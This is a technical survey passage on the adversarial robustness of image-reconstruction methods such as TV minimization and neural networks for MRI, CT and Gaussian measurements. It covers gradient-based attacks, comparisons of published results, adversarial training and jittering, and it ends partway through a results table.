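With 256 measurements, the adjoint has a higher worst-case gain than the pseudo-inverse (2.75 versus 1.33), but it also produces an image with a larger norm. For a digit of norm 10, Aᵀy has a norm of about 20 and A†y a norm of about 5.7. A measurement perturbation of norm 1 therefore changes Aᵀy by at most 14% of its norm and A†y by at most 23%.

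Even without a perturbation, the adjoint also gives a noisier image than the pseudo-inverse. Aᵀy contains a full-strength copy of the image plus noise-like interference about √(n/m) times as strong. For the pseudo-inverse, the corresponding ratio is √(n/m − 1). With 100 measurements of 784 pixels, the setting of Raj and colleagues, the ratios are 2.8 and 2.6, so the choice hardly matters, and they fed Aᵀy to their networks. With 300 measurements, one of the settings of Genzel and colleagues, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.3, which may partly explain why Aᵀy worked less well for them as an input. Aᵀy contains the same information as A†y, since A†y equals Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y and either image determines the other. But converting one into the other mixes all the pixels, which is hard for a convolutional network that works mostly on small neighborhoods.

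The Tikhonov inverse, known in statistics as ridge regression, gives up on fitting the measurements exactly. It returns the image z that minimizes

‖Az − y‖² + α‖z‖²

and so multiplies the component along uᵢ by σᵢ/(σᵢ² + α). As α goes to zero, this becomes the pseudo-inverse. For any positive α the gain can never exceed 1/(2√α), whatever the matrix. With α = 0.02 the limit is about 3.5, which removes most of the 17-fold gain at 700 measurements. The price is that the weakest component of the image also shrinks, to about 15% of its true size. In regression, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports that a small ridge penalty removes the peak in test error on both synthetic and real data.

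With 256 measurements, the same α lowers the worst gain only from 1.33 to 1.29, because no singular value is small enough for the penalty to have much effect. The penalty also does nothing for the null space, which is the larger problem at that size. Genzel and colleagues remark that Tikhonov regularization is known to work poorly with subsampled Gaussian measurements.

They nevertheless chose a generalized version of it as their first stage, also with α = 0.02. It penalizes the differences between neighboring values instead of the length of the image:

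(AᵀA + α∇ᵀ∇)⁻¹Aᵀy

where ∇ is the matrix that computes those differences. This changes what happens in the null space. The pseudo-inverse and the ordinary Tikhonov inverse put nothing there, while the generalized version fills it with whatever makes the image smoothest. In the two-pixel example with a very small α, it returns (1.43, 1.43) instead of (1.2, 1.6). The true image is (2, 1), so the error falls from 1 to 0.71. The gain rises slightly, from 0.2 to 0.202. Some increase is the rule for linear methods that fit the data exactly: the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest possible image change for every e, so anything added from the null space can only lengthen it.

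Genzel and colleagues also let the network learn the first stage, a 784 by 300 matrix for the digits, starting from the generalized Tikhonov matrix. This improved reconstructions from Gaussian measurements but gave no clear advantage for Fourier measurements, which they attributed to the inverse Fourier transform already being close to the best choice. The gain of a learned first stage no longer follows from the singular values of A, so bounding it requires computing the largest singular value of the trained matrix. In the theory of Raj and colleagues, training a linear reconstruction against worst-case perturbations leads to another filter, which levels off the largest gains.

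Applying the data step of an unrolled network once to a blank image gives a multiple of the adjoint image Aᵀy. Repeating it indefinitely leads to the pseudo-inverse solution A†y if the step size λ is at most 1/σ_max², as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* proves. Stopping early acts much like a Tikhonov penalty, because the components with small singular values, which have the highest gain, are recovered last. With the largest allowed step size and 256 measurements of 784 pixels, recovering half of the weakest component takes nine steps. With 700 measurements, it takes about 860, far more than an unrolled network applies. The data steps alone would therefore never build up the full 17-fold gain, although the trained clean-up between them can add gain of its own.

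## Finding the worst perturbation, and what such attacks have shown

For the pseudo-inverse alone, the singular values of A give the worst perturbation without any search. There is no such formula for a neural network or for TV minimization, so researchers look for it numerically. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which starts from a small perturbation and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the error fastest, without exceeding the budget. (Many papers call it projected gradient descent, because maximizing the error is the same as minimizing its negative.)

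### Projected gradient ascent, step by step

The attacker wants to maximize the squared error ‖f(y + e) − x‖², where f is the whole reconstruction method. The search runs like this:

1. Draw a random perturbation e of norm at most ε.
2. Reconstruct from y + e and subtract the true image x. The result is an error image.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to e, which is 2Jᵀ(f(y + e) − x). The matrix J holds the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every measurement.
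4. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add it to e.
5. If e is now longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖e‖. This is the projection, which moves e to the nearest point within the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random e. Keep the worst perturbation from all the restarts.

With 300 measurements and 784 pixels, J has 235,200 entries, but the software never builds the full matrix. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients in training, passes the error image backward through the network and then through the transpose of the first stage. This takes about as much computation as a few reconstructions.

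In the two-pixel example, the pseudo-inverse has a squared error of 1 + 0.04e², so the gradient is 0.08e. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the step size is 50 and the search starts at e = 0.05. The gradient is 0.004, so the first step adds 0.2 and gives e = 0.25. The second adds 1 and gives 1.25, which the projection cuts back to 0.5. Further steps leave e at 0.5, where the error is √1.01, the true worst case. A search starting at e = 0 would never move, because the error is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. The same happens with any differentiable method if the attacker maximizes the change in the reconstruction instead of the error, which is one reason to start from a random point.

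The search also works well for the pseudo-inverse of a larger matrix. Each step multiplies the component of e along the left singular vector uᵢ by 1 + 2s/σᵢ², where s is the step size. The component with the smallest singular value grows fastest, and after enough steps and projections only that component remains. Almost every starting point therefore leads to the worst perturbation. With a neural network, J changes from point to point, and the search can reach different local maxima from different starting points.

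Genzel and colleagues replaced the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each measurement using its recent gradients. When attacking the networks for Gaussian measurements, they took 300 steps from each of 200 random starts for one-dimensional signals, and 100 steps from each of 100 starts for handwritten digits. They used fewer than ten starts for the much larger MRI and CT images. Together, their experiments took more than two years of GPU time.

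### Attacking classical methods

TV minimization returns the solution of an optimization problem, so its output has no explicit formula to differentiate. An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one measurement at a time and solving the problem again, but with 300 measurements this takes 301 reconstructions per step.

Genzel and colleagues instead unrolled the solver. They solved the TV problem with ADMM, an algorithm that breaks it into simple updates and repeats them thousands of times. The updates, written out in sequence, look like the layers of a very deep network, and automatic differentiation can pass through them. But differentiating through so many updates takes a lot of memory, and numerical errors build up over the iterations. For the Gaussian experiments, they therefore ran 50,000 iterations to get close to the solution and differentiated through only the next 2,000.

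Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, avoided unrolling by searching for the perturbation and a damaged image at the same time. Their example is ℓ1 minimization, which looks for an image with few large wavelet coefficients. If z is the candidate image and H the wavelet transform, the attacker takes steps that reduce

½‖Az − (Ax + e)‖² + λ‖Hz‖₁ − β‖z − x‖²

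over both z and e, and projects e back to the budget after each step. The first two terms are what the reconstruction method itself minimizes. The last term rewards the candidate for moving away from the true image. Each step on e then moves it toward A(z − x), the measurement change that would make the wrong image fit the data perfectly.

This objective has no minimum, because z can move along the null space, where the last term eventually outweighs the ℓ1 penalty. The attacker therefore stops after a few steps, discards z, and runs the ordinary solver on Ax + e to measure how much damage e does. The method also works for untrained networks, which recover an image by fitting the weights of a randomly initialized network to a single scan.

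### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The error a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum. A further problem for TV is that the gradient through a shortened solver is only approximate.

An attack can miss the worst perturbation, which makes it hard to compare two methods. If an attack causes an error of 51% with TV and 18% with a network, TV's worst-case error is at least 51%, but the network's could be just as large in a direction that the search missed. Darestani and colleagues declined to rank their methods for this reason, although their curves seemed to show an order.

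Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof their search finds the worst perturbation, but they give two reasons to trust it. The gap between adversarial and random noise was consistent across their experiments, and the same search exposed a sharp rise in error in a network trained without noise. The second reason is more convincing, since a search could also fail consistently. In the Gaussian experiments, they ran only 30 steps per start against TV, compared with 100 or 300 against the networks. A weaker search can only make TV look better, so it cannot explain the cases in which the networks did better than TV.

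### Results for Gaussian matrices

Genzel and colleagues compared TV with several networks in their Gaussian experiments on piecewise-constant signals (100 measurements of 256 values) and MNIST digits (300 measurements of 784 pixels). They trained all the networks with random noise added to the measurements. The networks included the U-Net, the unrolled ItNet and the Tiramisu, a relative of the U-Net in which each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The version of the Tiramisu discussed below also learns its first stage. TV had a different advantage, because its solver was given the exact noise level.

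The tables give the average error over 50 test signals as a percentage of the norm of the true signal. The noise level is a percentage of the norm of the clean measurements. For the piecewise-constant signals the errors were:

| Method | No noise | 1% adversarial | 2% adversarial | 6% adversarial | 6% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.00 | 3.36 | 6.63 | 17.21 | 9.74 |
| U-Net | 2.53 | 4.49 | 7.29 | 18.27 | 7.70 |
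| Tiramisu | 0.98 | 2.74 | 5.32 | 16.43 | 5.98 |
| ItNet | 0.45 | 1.80 | 4.50 | 16.42 | 5.33 |

This is the fairer of the two comparisons, since TV is designed for piecewise-constant signals and recovers them exactly when there is no noise. Under attack, the U-Net did slightly worse than TV at every noise level. ItNet did clearly better than TV at 1% and 2% noise, but at 6% all four methods were within two percentage points of each other, and the errors varied by about three points from signal to signal. So the networks were about as robust as TV here, and only the better ones had a real advantage, at low noise.

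For the digits the differences were much larger:

| Method | No noise | 1% adversarial | 5% adversarial | 10% adversarial | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 15.32 | 20.50 | 35.92 | 50.85 | 34.20 |
| U-Net | 9.79 | 10.71 | 15.71 | 25.08 | 12.37 |
| Tiramisu | 7.64 | 8.36 | 11.94 | 18.25 | 9.88 |
| ItNet | 2.47 | 3.53 | 9.35 | 18.06 | 7.32 |

TV is a weak reference method here. Genzel and colleagues treated each digit as a single sequence of 784 values, so TV penalized brightness differences along each image row but not between one row and the next. Its reconstructions had horizontal streaks and an error of 15% even without noise. A two-dimensional version would probably have done better. The networks also used one-dimensional filters, but they could learn how the rows fit together from 60,000 training digits.

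In the digit experiments, the search raised the Tiramisu's error by little more than the minimum expected of any faithful method. Because the entries of A have variance 1/m, A roughly preserves the distance between two images, so a method that tells images apart correctly needs a gain of about 1. Under 10% adversarial noise, the Tiramisu's error rose by 10.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a gain of at least about 1.06. ItNet's error rose by 15.6 points and TV's by 35.5.

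Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between adversarial and random noise as comparable for all methods. That holds for the difference in percentage points, which is 17 for TV and between 8 and 13 for the networks in the digit table, but not for the ratio. At 10% noise, the adversarial error was 1.5 times the random one for TV and 2.5 times for ItNet, mainly because ItNet removed random noise so well. Testing with random noise alone would therefore make the networks look better than they are.

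They also trained a classifier to recognize the digits in the reconstructed images and attacked the two stages together, maximizing the score of the highest-scoring wrong digit minus the score of the right one. Accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations but fell to zero as they grew, whether a network or TV had reconstructed the image. In their example, every reconstruction still looked like a 9, but the classifier no longer labeled it as one. A stable reconstruction method therefore does not prevent errors in a fragile program that processes its output.

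### Fourier and Radon measurements: the early disagreement

The other attack studies in this section used Fourier or Radon measurements. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs* (2020), the published version of their 2019 paper, Antun, Renna and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods. One of the six networks they tested, Deep MRI, reconstructs heart scans from a third of the frequencies. They stopped the search at three points to get perturbations of increasing size. The largest ruined the image so badly that a doctor would reject it. The smallest was invisible in the original image but caused an artefact that was hard to recognize as false. The artefact remained when they added random noise a quarter as large as this perturbation.

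With AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol drawn into a brain scan faded away as the measurement perturbation grew, and the result resembled ordinary scanner noise. The CT network Med-50 was only moderately unstable. A compressed-sensing method given the same perturbed data as each network was hardly affected.

Antun and colleagues also tested networks with more measurements than the networks were trained on. Three produced worse images, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved as a classical method would. No adversary was involved, so this weakness is separate from the sensitivity to small perturbations.

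In their own Fourier experiments, Genzel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, adversarial noise of 2.5% raised TV's average error from 8.4% to 13.0%, but the U-Net's only from 8.2% to 9.8%. On synthetic images of ellipses at 8% noise, the methods' errors were again close, at 20.7% for TV and 19.0% for ItNet.

The gap between the errors caused by adversarial and random noise was much wider for the ellipses than for the Gaussian digits. For the ellipses, 8% random noise gave ItNet an error of 2.5%, less than a seventh of the adversarial error. One likely reason is that random noise spread over 10,941 measurements puts far less of its norm into the few harmful directions than noise spread over 300.

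Darestani and colleagues attacked four reconstruction methods on ten fastMRI knee images, using 15-coil data with a quarter of the usual measurements. Two of the methods were trained networks, a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet). VarNet is an unrolled network that also estimates the coil sensitivities. The other two methods were ConvDecoder, an untrained network, and ℓ1 minimization. The team searched for perturbations against each method separately, then tested every perturbation on all four.

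Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations made for it. Perturbations made for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1 minimization, as Antun and colleagues had found for their networks and classical methods. But perturbations made for ℓ1 minimization damaged it seriously and the U-Net only mildly. Replacing the wavelet transform in ℓ1 minimization with a Fourier or cosine transform did not remove the weakness.

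### What explains the disagreement

The choice of comparison method explains most of the conflict. Antun and colleagues searched only for perturbations against the networks. Testing a sparse-recovery method on those perturbations shows that the network caused the damage, which was the purpose of their check, but measuring the sparse-recovery method's worst case requires attacking that method too. As Darestani and colleagues point out, both sets of measurements can be correct.

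Training noise probably explains another part. Genzel and colleagues added noise during training and suspected that the networks of Antun and colleagues were trained without it. However, Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP as trained with white noise on its Fourier samples, and they still found it unstable. The amount of noise, the architecture and the training data may all matter, but no experiment in these three papers varied them one at a time on the same networks.

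The studies also measured different things. Antun and colleagues judged images by eye, Genzel and colleagues computed the distance to the true image, and Darestani and colleagues searched for the largest change from the unperturbed reconstruction. These measures can rank methods differently even on identical data. In the digit experiment at 10% noise, ItNet and the Tiramisu had almost the same error, but ItNet's had risen by 5 points more because it started lower, so the Tiramisu is more stable if judged by the rise in error.

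Genzel and colleagues also tested whether their attacks transferred between reconstruction methods. They perturbed Fourier measurements of the ellipse images to damage ItNet's reconstructions, then reconstructed the same measurements with TV. The same false ellipses appeared, much as the artefacts in their CT experiment were already present in the first-stage image. The researchers concluded that the attack had added real features to the measurements and that the networks had reconstructed them faithfully. Perturbations designed to damage TV reconstructions did not harm the networks.

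Antun and colleagues had seen the opposite pattern, in which artefacts appeared in the network's image but not in the classical one. Plausibly, their networks had weaknesses that the noise-trained networks had mostly lost, so the noise-trained networks could be fooled mainly by data that really did resemble another image. Nobody has repeated this transfer test in the Gaussian experiments described here, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for random matrices.

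Darestani and colleagues also compared the four methods without an adversary. When they switched from knee scans to brain scans, or to knee scans from another source, image quality dropped by similar amounts for all four. On 22 knee images with marked pathologies, VarNet reproduced the marked regions most accurately and ℓ1 minimization least accurately. These results are probably more useful than the adversarial ones to a hospital choosing between the methods.

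### Small artefacts that the Euclidean norm hides

The Euclidean norm adds up errors over the whole image, so it can be the same for faint noise everywhere and for one bright false spot, though a doctor would worry more about the spot. In 2022, Alaifari and colleagues modified the attack to concentrate the damage in one place. They counted only the change inside a disc with a radius of five pixels, repeated the search for discs centered on an 8-by-8 grid of positions, and kept the perturbation that caused the largest change in any single pixel. The budget still limited the Euclidean norm of e.

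They compared TV with two Tiramisu networks trained with noise, using Fourier measurements of 50 synthetic ellipse images of 256 by 256 pixels. Against TV, the attack typically produced a single bright pixel, often far brighter than anything in the original. To see how much of this spike TV had added, they divided its height by the largest pixel value in A†e, the image change that corresponds to the perturbation.

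For TV this amplification was close to the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements, regardless of the noise level:

| Pixels per measurement | Amplification by TV |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | 8.1 to 9.8 |
| 6.0 | 5.6 to 6.9 |
| 3.1 | 3.0 to 3.6 |

The networks, tested only at 6.0 pixels per measurement, behaved differently. At 0.5% noise, the Tiramisu with a fixed first stage amplified the largest pixel by a factor of 7.3 on average, slightly more than TV. The factor fell to 3.2 at 2% noise and 1.8 at 10%. So the networks resisted this attack better than TV only when the noise was above about 1%. Perturbations made for a network again harmed TV, but those made for TV left no visible artefact in the networks' images.

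The spikes follow from the exact-recovery theorems that make TV attractive. Suppose we measure m of the n Fourier coefficients of a one-dimensional image with n pixels. Let δ be an image with one pixel equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each of its Fourier coefficients has size 1/√n, so the perturbation e = Aδ has norm √(m/n). The pseudo-inverse rebuilds the spike from only m of its n equally strong frequency components, so the highest pixel in A†e is m/n.

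Suppose that TV recovers both x and x + δ exactly from clean measurements. The perturbed vector y + e is the clean measurement vector of x + δ, so TV returns x + δ. A bump of height m/n in the perturbation therefore becomes a spike of height 1, an amplification of n/m. In the Euclidean norm, the gain is only √(n/m), or about 2.4 at 6.0 pixels per measurement, which partly explains why the earlier Euclidean attacks did not draw attention to spikes.

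Adding one spike to a piecewise-constant image creates only two more jumps, so the recovery theorems usually cover x + δ as well as x. Alaifari and colleagues note that the number of random Fourier measurements the theorems require grows only with the logarithm of n. If a scanner takes only that many measurements, the amplification grows without limit as the resolution increases. The argument extends to other small shapes, but the guaranteed amplification is lower for shapes that cover more pixels.

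This argument holds even if the TV solver works correctly. Any method that can recover an isolated bright pixel will also produce one when the measurements indicate one. A network trained on smooth ellipses can suppress the spike because it has learned that such pixels are unlikely, but it might also suppress a real one. Alaifari and colleagues caution that training with noise reduces a network's ability to recover detail, and they expect networks trained with less noise to amplify perturbations differently.

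Their experiments do not cover Gaussian matrices, but the same reasoning should apply because the pseudo-inverse of a Gaussian matrix also keeps about m/n of a spike's height on average. For the 256-value signals with 100 measurements, which TV recovers exactly, the amplification would be about 2.6.

### Inserting a false detail into an MRI scan

The attacks described so far are designed to do as much damage as possible, of any kind. The white-line attack of Buğday and colleagues, from February 2026, is designed to make a chosen detail appear. The attacker minimizes the sum of two mean squared differences. The first is between the perturbed reconstruction and the desired picture, inside the region of the line. The second is between the perturbed and unperturbed reconstructions, everywhere else. Because each is averaged over its own region, the short line counts as much as the rest of the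 image.

Buğday and colleagues limited each entry of the perturbation to one millionth, which changes the search slightly. Each step moves every entry up or down by a tenth of that limit, depending only on the sign of its gradient, and the projection cuts off any entry that exceeds the limit. They ran 150 steps and kept the best perturbation, which altered only the real parts of the complex measurements.

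The attacks targeted pretrained versions of the U-Net and VarNet on fastMRI scans of knees and brains, so these results again concern Fourier measurements. The perturbation changed the zero-filled image by only about 1% to 2% on average, but it changed the network's reconstruction by between 10% (VarNet on brain scans) and 76% (the U-Net on brain scans).

These numbers show that the networks are unstable, but also suggest that the attacker had limited control over the result. A thin line should change a picture only slightly, so an average change of 76% means much else had changed too. Buğday and colleagues report distortions far outside the target region, including false folds in brain scans and altered knee joints. They take the very small final values of their objective as a sign of success, but those values also depend on the brightness scale of the images.

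The published pseudocode clips the real parts of the perturbed measurements to between 0 and 1, although MRI measurements can be negative. If the experiments followed it literally, the networks received data during the search that differed from the original by more than the stated limit on the perturbation.

Buğday and colleagues note that their result conflicts with that of Genzel and colleagues and that researchers have not agreed on whether classical or learned methods are more robust. Buğday and colleagues did not attack a classical method, so their experiments cannot settle the question. They also used existing networks, while Genzel and colleagues trained theirs with added noise, so the results may conflict only because the networks differ.

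They then tested whether a hospital could detect the false details by comparing the network's image with a TV reconstruction of the same data. They computed three common measures of similarity between the two images, for both clean and perturbed scans. The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely, so they could not reliably reveal the attack. All three measures summarize the whole image, so the ordinary differences between a TV image and a network image can easily outweigh a small false detail.

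## Training a reconstruction network to resist perturbed measurements

Comparing whole images does not reliably expose a false detail, so the reconstruction itself must be made more resistant to perturbations. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average squared error on example images. It is not designed to provide this resistance, because the examples almost never include the perturbations an adversary would choose.

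Adversarial training puts them there. Before each update of the weights, an attack searches for perturbations that damage the current network's output, and the update then reduces the error on the perturbed data. Raj and colleagues adapted this method from image classification by minimizing the average, over training images x, of

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ · max ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖²

where the maximum runs over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. This is a min-max problem, because training minimizes over the network's weights what the attack maximizes over e. The first term keeps the network accurate on unperturbed measurements, and λ sets how much the worst case counts. Raj and colleagues leave out the second term at the start, because the attack finds only random perturbations for an untrained network, and training on those makes it diverge.

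Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. One step of projected gradient ascent takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so even a short attack on every image multiplies the training time. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) found that training a U-Net to remove noise from color photographs took 9.7 GPU hours instead of 3.0 when they used three attack steps per image. A thorough attack, with many steps from many random starts, would take far longer. Adversarial training therefore relies on attacks much weaker than those used in the best tests, and a network may learn to resist only the weak ones.

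### A second network as the attacker

A cheaper option is to search for a single perturbation that does the most damage on average when added to every measurement vector. Raj and colleagues rejected this for training deep networks, because a shared perturbation need not be the worst one for any particular image. Instead they trained a second network, G, which takes a measurement vector and returns a perturbation for it in a single pass. The reconstruction network f minimizes, and G maximizes, the average of

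‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ₁‖f(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖² + λ₂ max{0, ‖G(Ax)‖² − ε}

The weight λ₂ is negative, so G is penalized for exceeding the budget. Because this is a penalty and not a projection, G can still exceed the budget when the added reconstruction error outweighs the penalty. The formula compares the squared norm with ε instead of ε², so a training budget of 2, taken literally, penalizes any norm above about 1.41.

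The algorithm divides each batch of 128 images into four groups of 32. It updates G on each group in turn and collects that group's perturbations right after the update, so that they fit those images more closely. It then updates f once on the whole batch, with and without the perturbations. G is not guaranteed to find perturbations as damaging as those found by gradient ascent, which Raj and colleagues used to test the finished networks.

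### The capped inverse

For a linear reconstruction, Raj and colleagues worked out the optimum by hand. They assume that the pixel values have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The optimal matrix is the pseudo-inverse, except that none of its factors 1/σᵢ may exceed a cap q:

q = Σσᵢ / (Σσᵢ² + λε²/(1 + λ))

Both sums run over the capped components only. The cap arises because the worst shared perturbation puts its whole budget on the component with the largest factor, so only that factor determines how much error the perturbation adds. Lowering that factor alone helps until it equals the next largest, after which both must be lowered together.

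The earlier two-by-two matrix multiplies the first pixel by 1 and the second by a = 0.01. The exact inverse multiplies the second measurement by 100, so a perturbation of 0.1 in that measurement changes the image by 10. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the formula gives q = 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.005), or 1.96, and the same perturbation changes the image by 0.196. But the second pixel comes back multiplied by 0.01 × 1.96, or about 0.02, so the reconstruction loses 98% of its value.

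By the min-max objective this is a good trade. Its average value is 1.96, compared with 100 for the exact inverse. Setting the second pixel to zero would give 2.01, though, so the optimum is hardly better than giving up on that pixel. A Tikhonov inverse with α = 0.005 would treat the second pixel in the same way, but it would also shrink the first by 0.5%, which the cap leaves alone. (The formula for a single capped component holds here only while a is above about 0.005. For smaller a, it gives a factor below 1, and the true optimum caps both components at a value close to 1.)

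A bigger limitation is that the proof uses one perturbation for all images, the version that Raj and colleagues had rejected for training. A shared perturbation cannot match the sign of what the reconstruction has lost in each image, so in the example it adds only 0.04 to the average squared error of the capped inverse. If the second pixel is Gaussian and the adversary chooses the sign separately for each image, the perturbation adds 0.35. The capped inverse's objective then rises to 2.27, so setting the pixel to zero would be better, with an objective of 2.01.

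Raj and colleagues checked the theorem by training a linear network on 50,000 random signals, again with a shared perturbation, using their badly conditioned 10-by-20 matrix. The learned matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4% of its norm. The ratio of largest to smallest singular value was 19.3 for the learned matrix and 19.2 for the predicted one.

For an ordinary wide Gaussian matrix, the formula caps few components. With 256 measurements of 784 pixels, λ = 1 and a budget of 1, it caps about 11 of the 256 and lowers the worst gain from 1.33 to about 1.13.

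### Tests on digits and faces

Raj and colleagues then trained convolutional networks against the generator G. They used 100 measurements and a training budget of 2 for MNIST digits, and 1,000 measurements and a training budget of 3 for CelebA face photographs. They scaled the pixels to between −1 and 1, so a digit has a norm of about 27 and a budget of 2 is about 7% of the norm of its measurements.

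They compared these networks with three others of the same design. One had no special training, another used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the third was a Parseval network, whose training pushes each layer's weight matrix toward orthonormal rows or columns to keep the layer from enlarging the difference between two inputs. Parseval training also uses only a penalty, with a weight of 0.00001, and does not guarantee a small gain.

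Under attack, the adversarially trained networks had the lowest average worst-case error on both datasets, with both Gaussian and cosine-transform matrices. With cosine-transform measurements, all the networks were about equally accurate without a perturbation, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the perturbation budget. With Gaussian measurements, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate even without a perturbation, and their advantage stayed roughly constant as the budget grew.

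Raj and colleagues take this as support for their linear theory, in which the cap has little effect when the matrix is well-conditioned. If the gap is constant, the worst-case error rose by about the same amount for every network as the perturbation budget grew. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made the Gaussian networks more accurate overall (Raj and colleagues call it an excellent regularizer) but hardly less sensitive to perturbations. Their example images do show fewer artifacts at large budgets, so there may be some benefit that the average doesn't show.

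The published version of the paper adds a test on anonymized clinical CT scans, in which Raj and colleagues report a significant gain in robustness for FBPConvNet, an existing network for low-dose CT.

In the Gaussian and cosine-transform tests, the comparison networks were trained on noiseless measurements, so the results don't show whether training with random noise would have worked as well as training with a learned adversary.

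### Random noise as a substitute

Instead of an attack, jittering adds fresh Gaussian noise w to the measurements y each time an image is used in training, and minimizes the average of ‖f(y + w) − x‖². In the timing test of Krainovic and colleagues, jittering took 3.0 GPU hours, the same as ordinary training.

Jittering, which adds random noise w to the measurements y during training, can help against adversarial perturbations even though the noise has no preferred direction. For small w, the output f(y + w) is close to f(y) + Jw, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the measurements. If each entry of w has variance s², the noise adds s² times the sum of the squared entries of J to the average squared error. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values of J, which measure the gain in different directions, so jittering pushes down the gain in every direction.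 An adversary exploits only the largest gain, which jittering reduces but does not specifically target.

This is enough for one simple problem. Krainovic and colleagues study linear denoising, where A is the identity and y is the signal plus random noise. The signals are Gaussian and lie in a known d-dimensional subspace. The adversary does choose e separately for each measurement vector. When d is large, the best method projects y onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor α below 1. Jittering at the right noise level leads to the same method.

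They also give the price of robustness as a formula. Let S be the average energy of the signal and N the average energy of the part of the random noise that lies in the subspace. For ε² below S, the most robust method has an average squared error on unperturbed data of

S·N / (S + N − ε²)

which grows with ε. With S = 1 and N = 0.1, the most accurate method uses α = 0.91 and has an error of 0.091. To withstand perturbations with ε² = 0.3, α has to fall to 0.73, and the error on unperturbed data rises by 38% to 0.125. In return, the average worst-case squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.57, only 11%. The jittering noise that produces this method has an energy of 0.26 in the subspace, close to the adversary's 0.3.

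If N is zero, there is no random noise and the error is also zero. The best method then does not shrink the signal, and robustness adds no error until the adversary's energy reaches that of the signal, from which point the best output is blank.

For a general matrix A, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the most robust linear method, and their simulations support it. The conjectured filter has a different shape from the Tikhonov filter that jittering produces. Without random noise, its gain for each singular value σ of A is the smaller of 1/σ and μσ, where μ depends on the perturbation budget. It inverts the strong components exactly and suppresses only the weak ones, while jittering shrinks every component a little. The two filters agree if all the singular values are equal. In simulations with steadily falling singular values, the loss from jittering was small.

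The relevant singular values are those of A restricted to the subspace. For a Gaussian matrix with 300 measurements and signals from a 30-dimensional subspace, they lie roughly between 0.68 and 1.32, even if the image has thousands of pixels. Jittering should therefore be close to the best linear method for signals with so few degrees of freedom. Real images do not lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, so this is at most weak evidence about deep networks.

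Krainovic and colleagues also tested deep networks on denoising photographs, deblurring photographs, and reconstructing single-coil knee MRI scans from a quarter of the frequencies. For each limit on perturbation size, they trained U-Nets at many noise levels and chose the one that worked best on separate data. In denoising, jittering matched adversarial training under attack and was more accurate on unperturbed data. In deblurring and MRI, it was more robust than ordinary training but less so than adversarial training. Jittering also produced smoother images, especially when tuned for large perturbations, and smoothing can remove real detail.

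Weight decay again did worse. It is equivalent to jittering for a linear denoiser, where the weights are the gains, but a deep network's weights are a poor guide to its gain. Directly penalizing an estimate of the sum of squared derivatives made the network about as robust as jittering did, with less smoothing, but each pass through the data took four times as long.

### Leaving the noise out

Genzel and colleagues trained their unrolled network, ItNet, twice on digits with 300 Gaussian measurements, once with jittering, where the noise level varied at random between zero and a maximum, and once on noiseless data. They then attacked both networks on a handwritten 3. The error of the network trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, or a perturbation of about 1.5 for a digit of norm 10. The comparison covers only one digit and one pair of networks, though the CT experiment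 described earlier supports the same conclusion.

They relate this to what specialists in inverse problems call an inverse crime, which is training or testing a method on simulated data that fit its own model perfectly. Training on such data favors reconstruction rules that are exact but extremely sensitive, because nothing in the training penalizes that sensitivity.

Real scans can have the same flaw. In fastMRI, the reference image comes from a complete, noisy scan, and researchers make the undersampled measurements by deleting some of that scan's frequencies. The remaining measurements therefore match the reference image exactly, including its noise. Krainovic and colleagues suggest that training on real data already adds some robustness, because such data usually contain slight noise. That seems right only if the reference image does not contain the same noise. If it does, the network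 learns to reproduce the noise, and Genzel and colleagues recommend adding more noise.

### From training images to new ones

A network that resists attacks on its training images may still fail on new ones. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, bounds this difference for ADMM-DAD, an unrolled network whose L layers imitate L rounds of ℓ1 minimization. All the layers share one learned transform, which turns the n pixels into N coefficients, with N larger than n. Given s training images, the gap between the average attacked error on those images and the expected attacked error on new ones grows at most like

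√(N·L·log(1 + ε)/s)

Earlier bounds for neural networks were proportional to ε and to a product of L factors, one per layer. Kouni instead counts the clearly different reconstruction maps that the learned transform can produce. This number depends on a constant that grows exponentially with L, but only its logarithm enters the bound.

This is a growth rate, and the bound's numerical value is far too large to be useful. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, n is 1,024, N is 10,240 and s is 50,000. The factor √(Nn/s) in the full bound is alone about 14, while the measured gaps were around 0.0001 or less.

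In those experiments, Kouni took 256 Gaussian measurements of each grayscale image and compared ADMM-DAD with ISTA-net, an unrolled network that learns an orthogonal transform instead. Both had ten layers, and training and testing used the same budget. The mean squared errors on new images were:

| Budget | ADMM-DAD, no attack | ADMM-DAD, attacked | ISTA-net, no attack | ISTA-net, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
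| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
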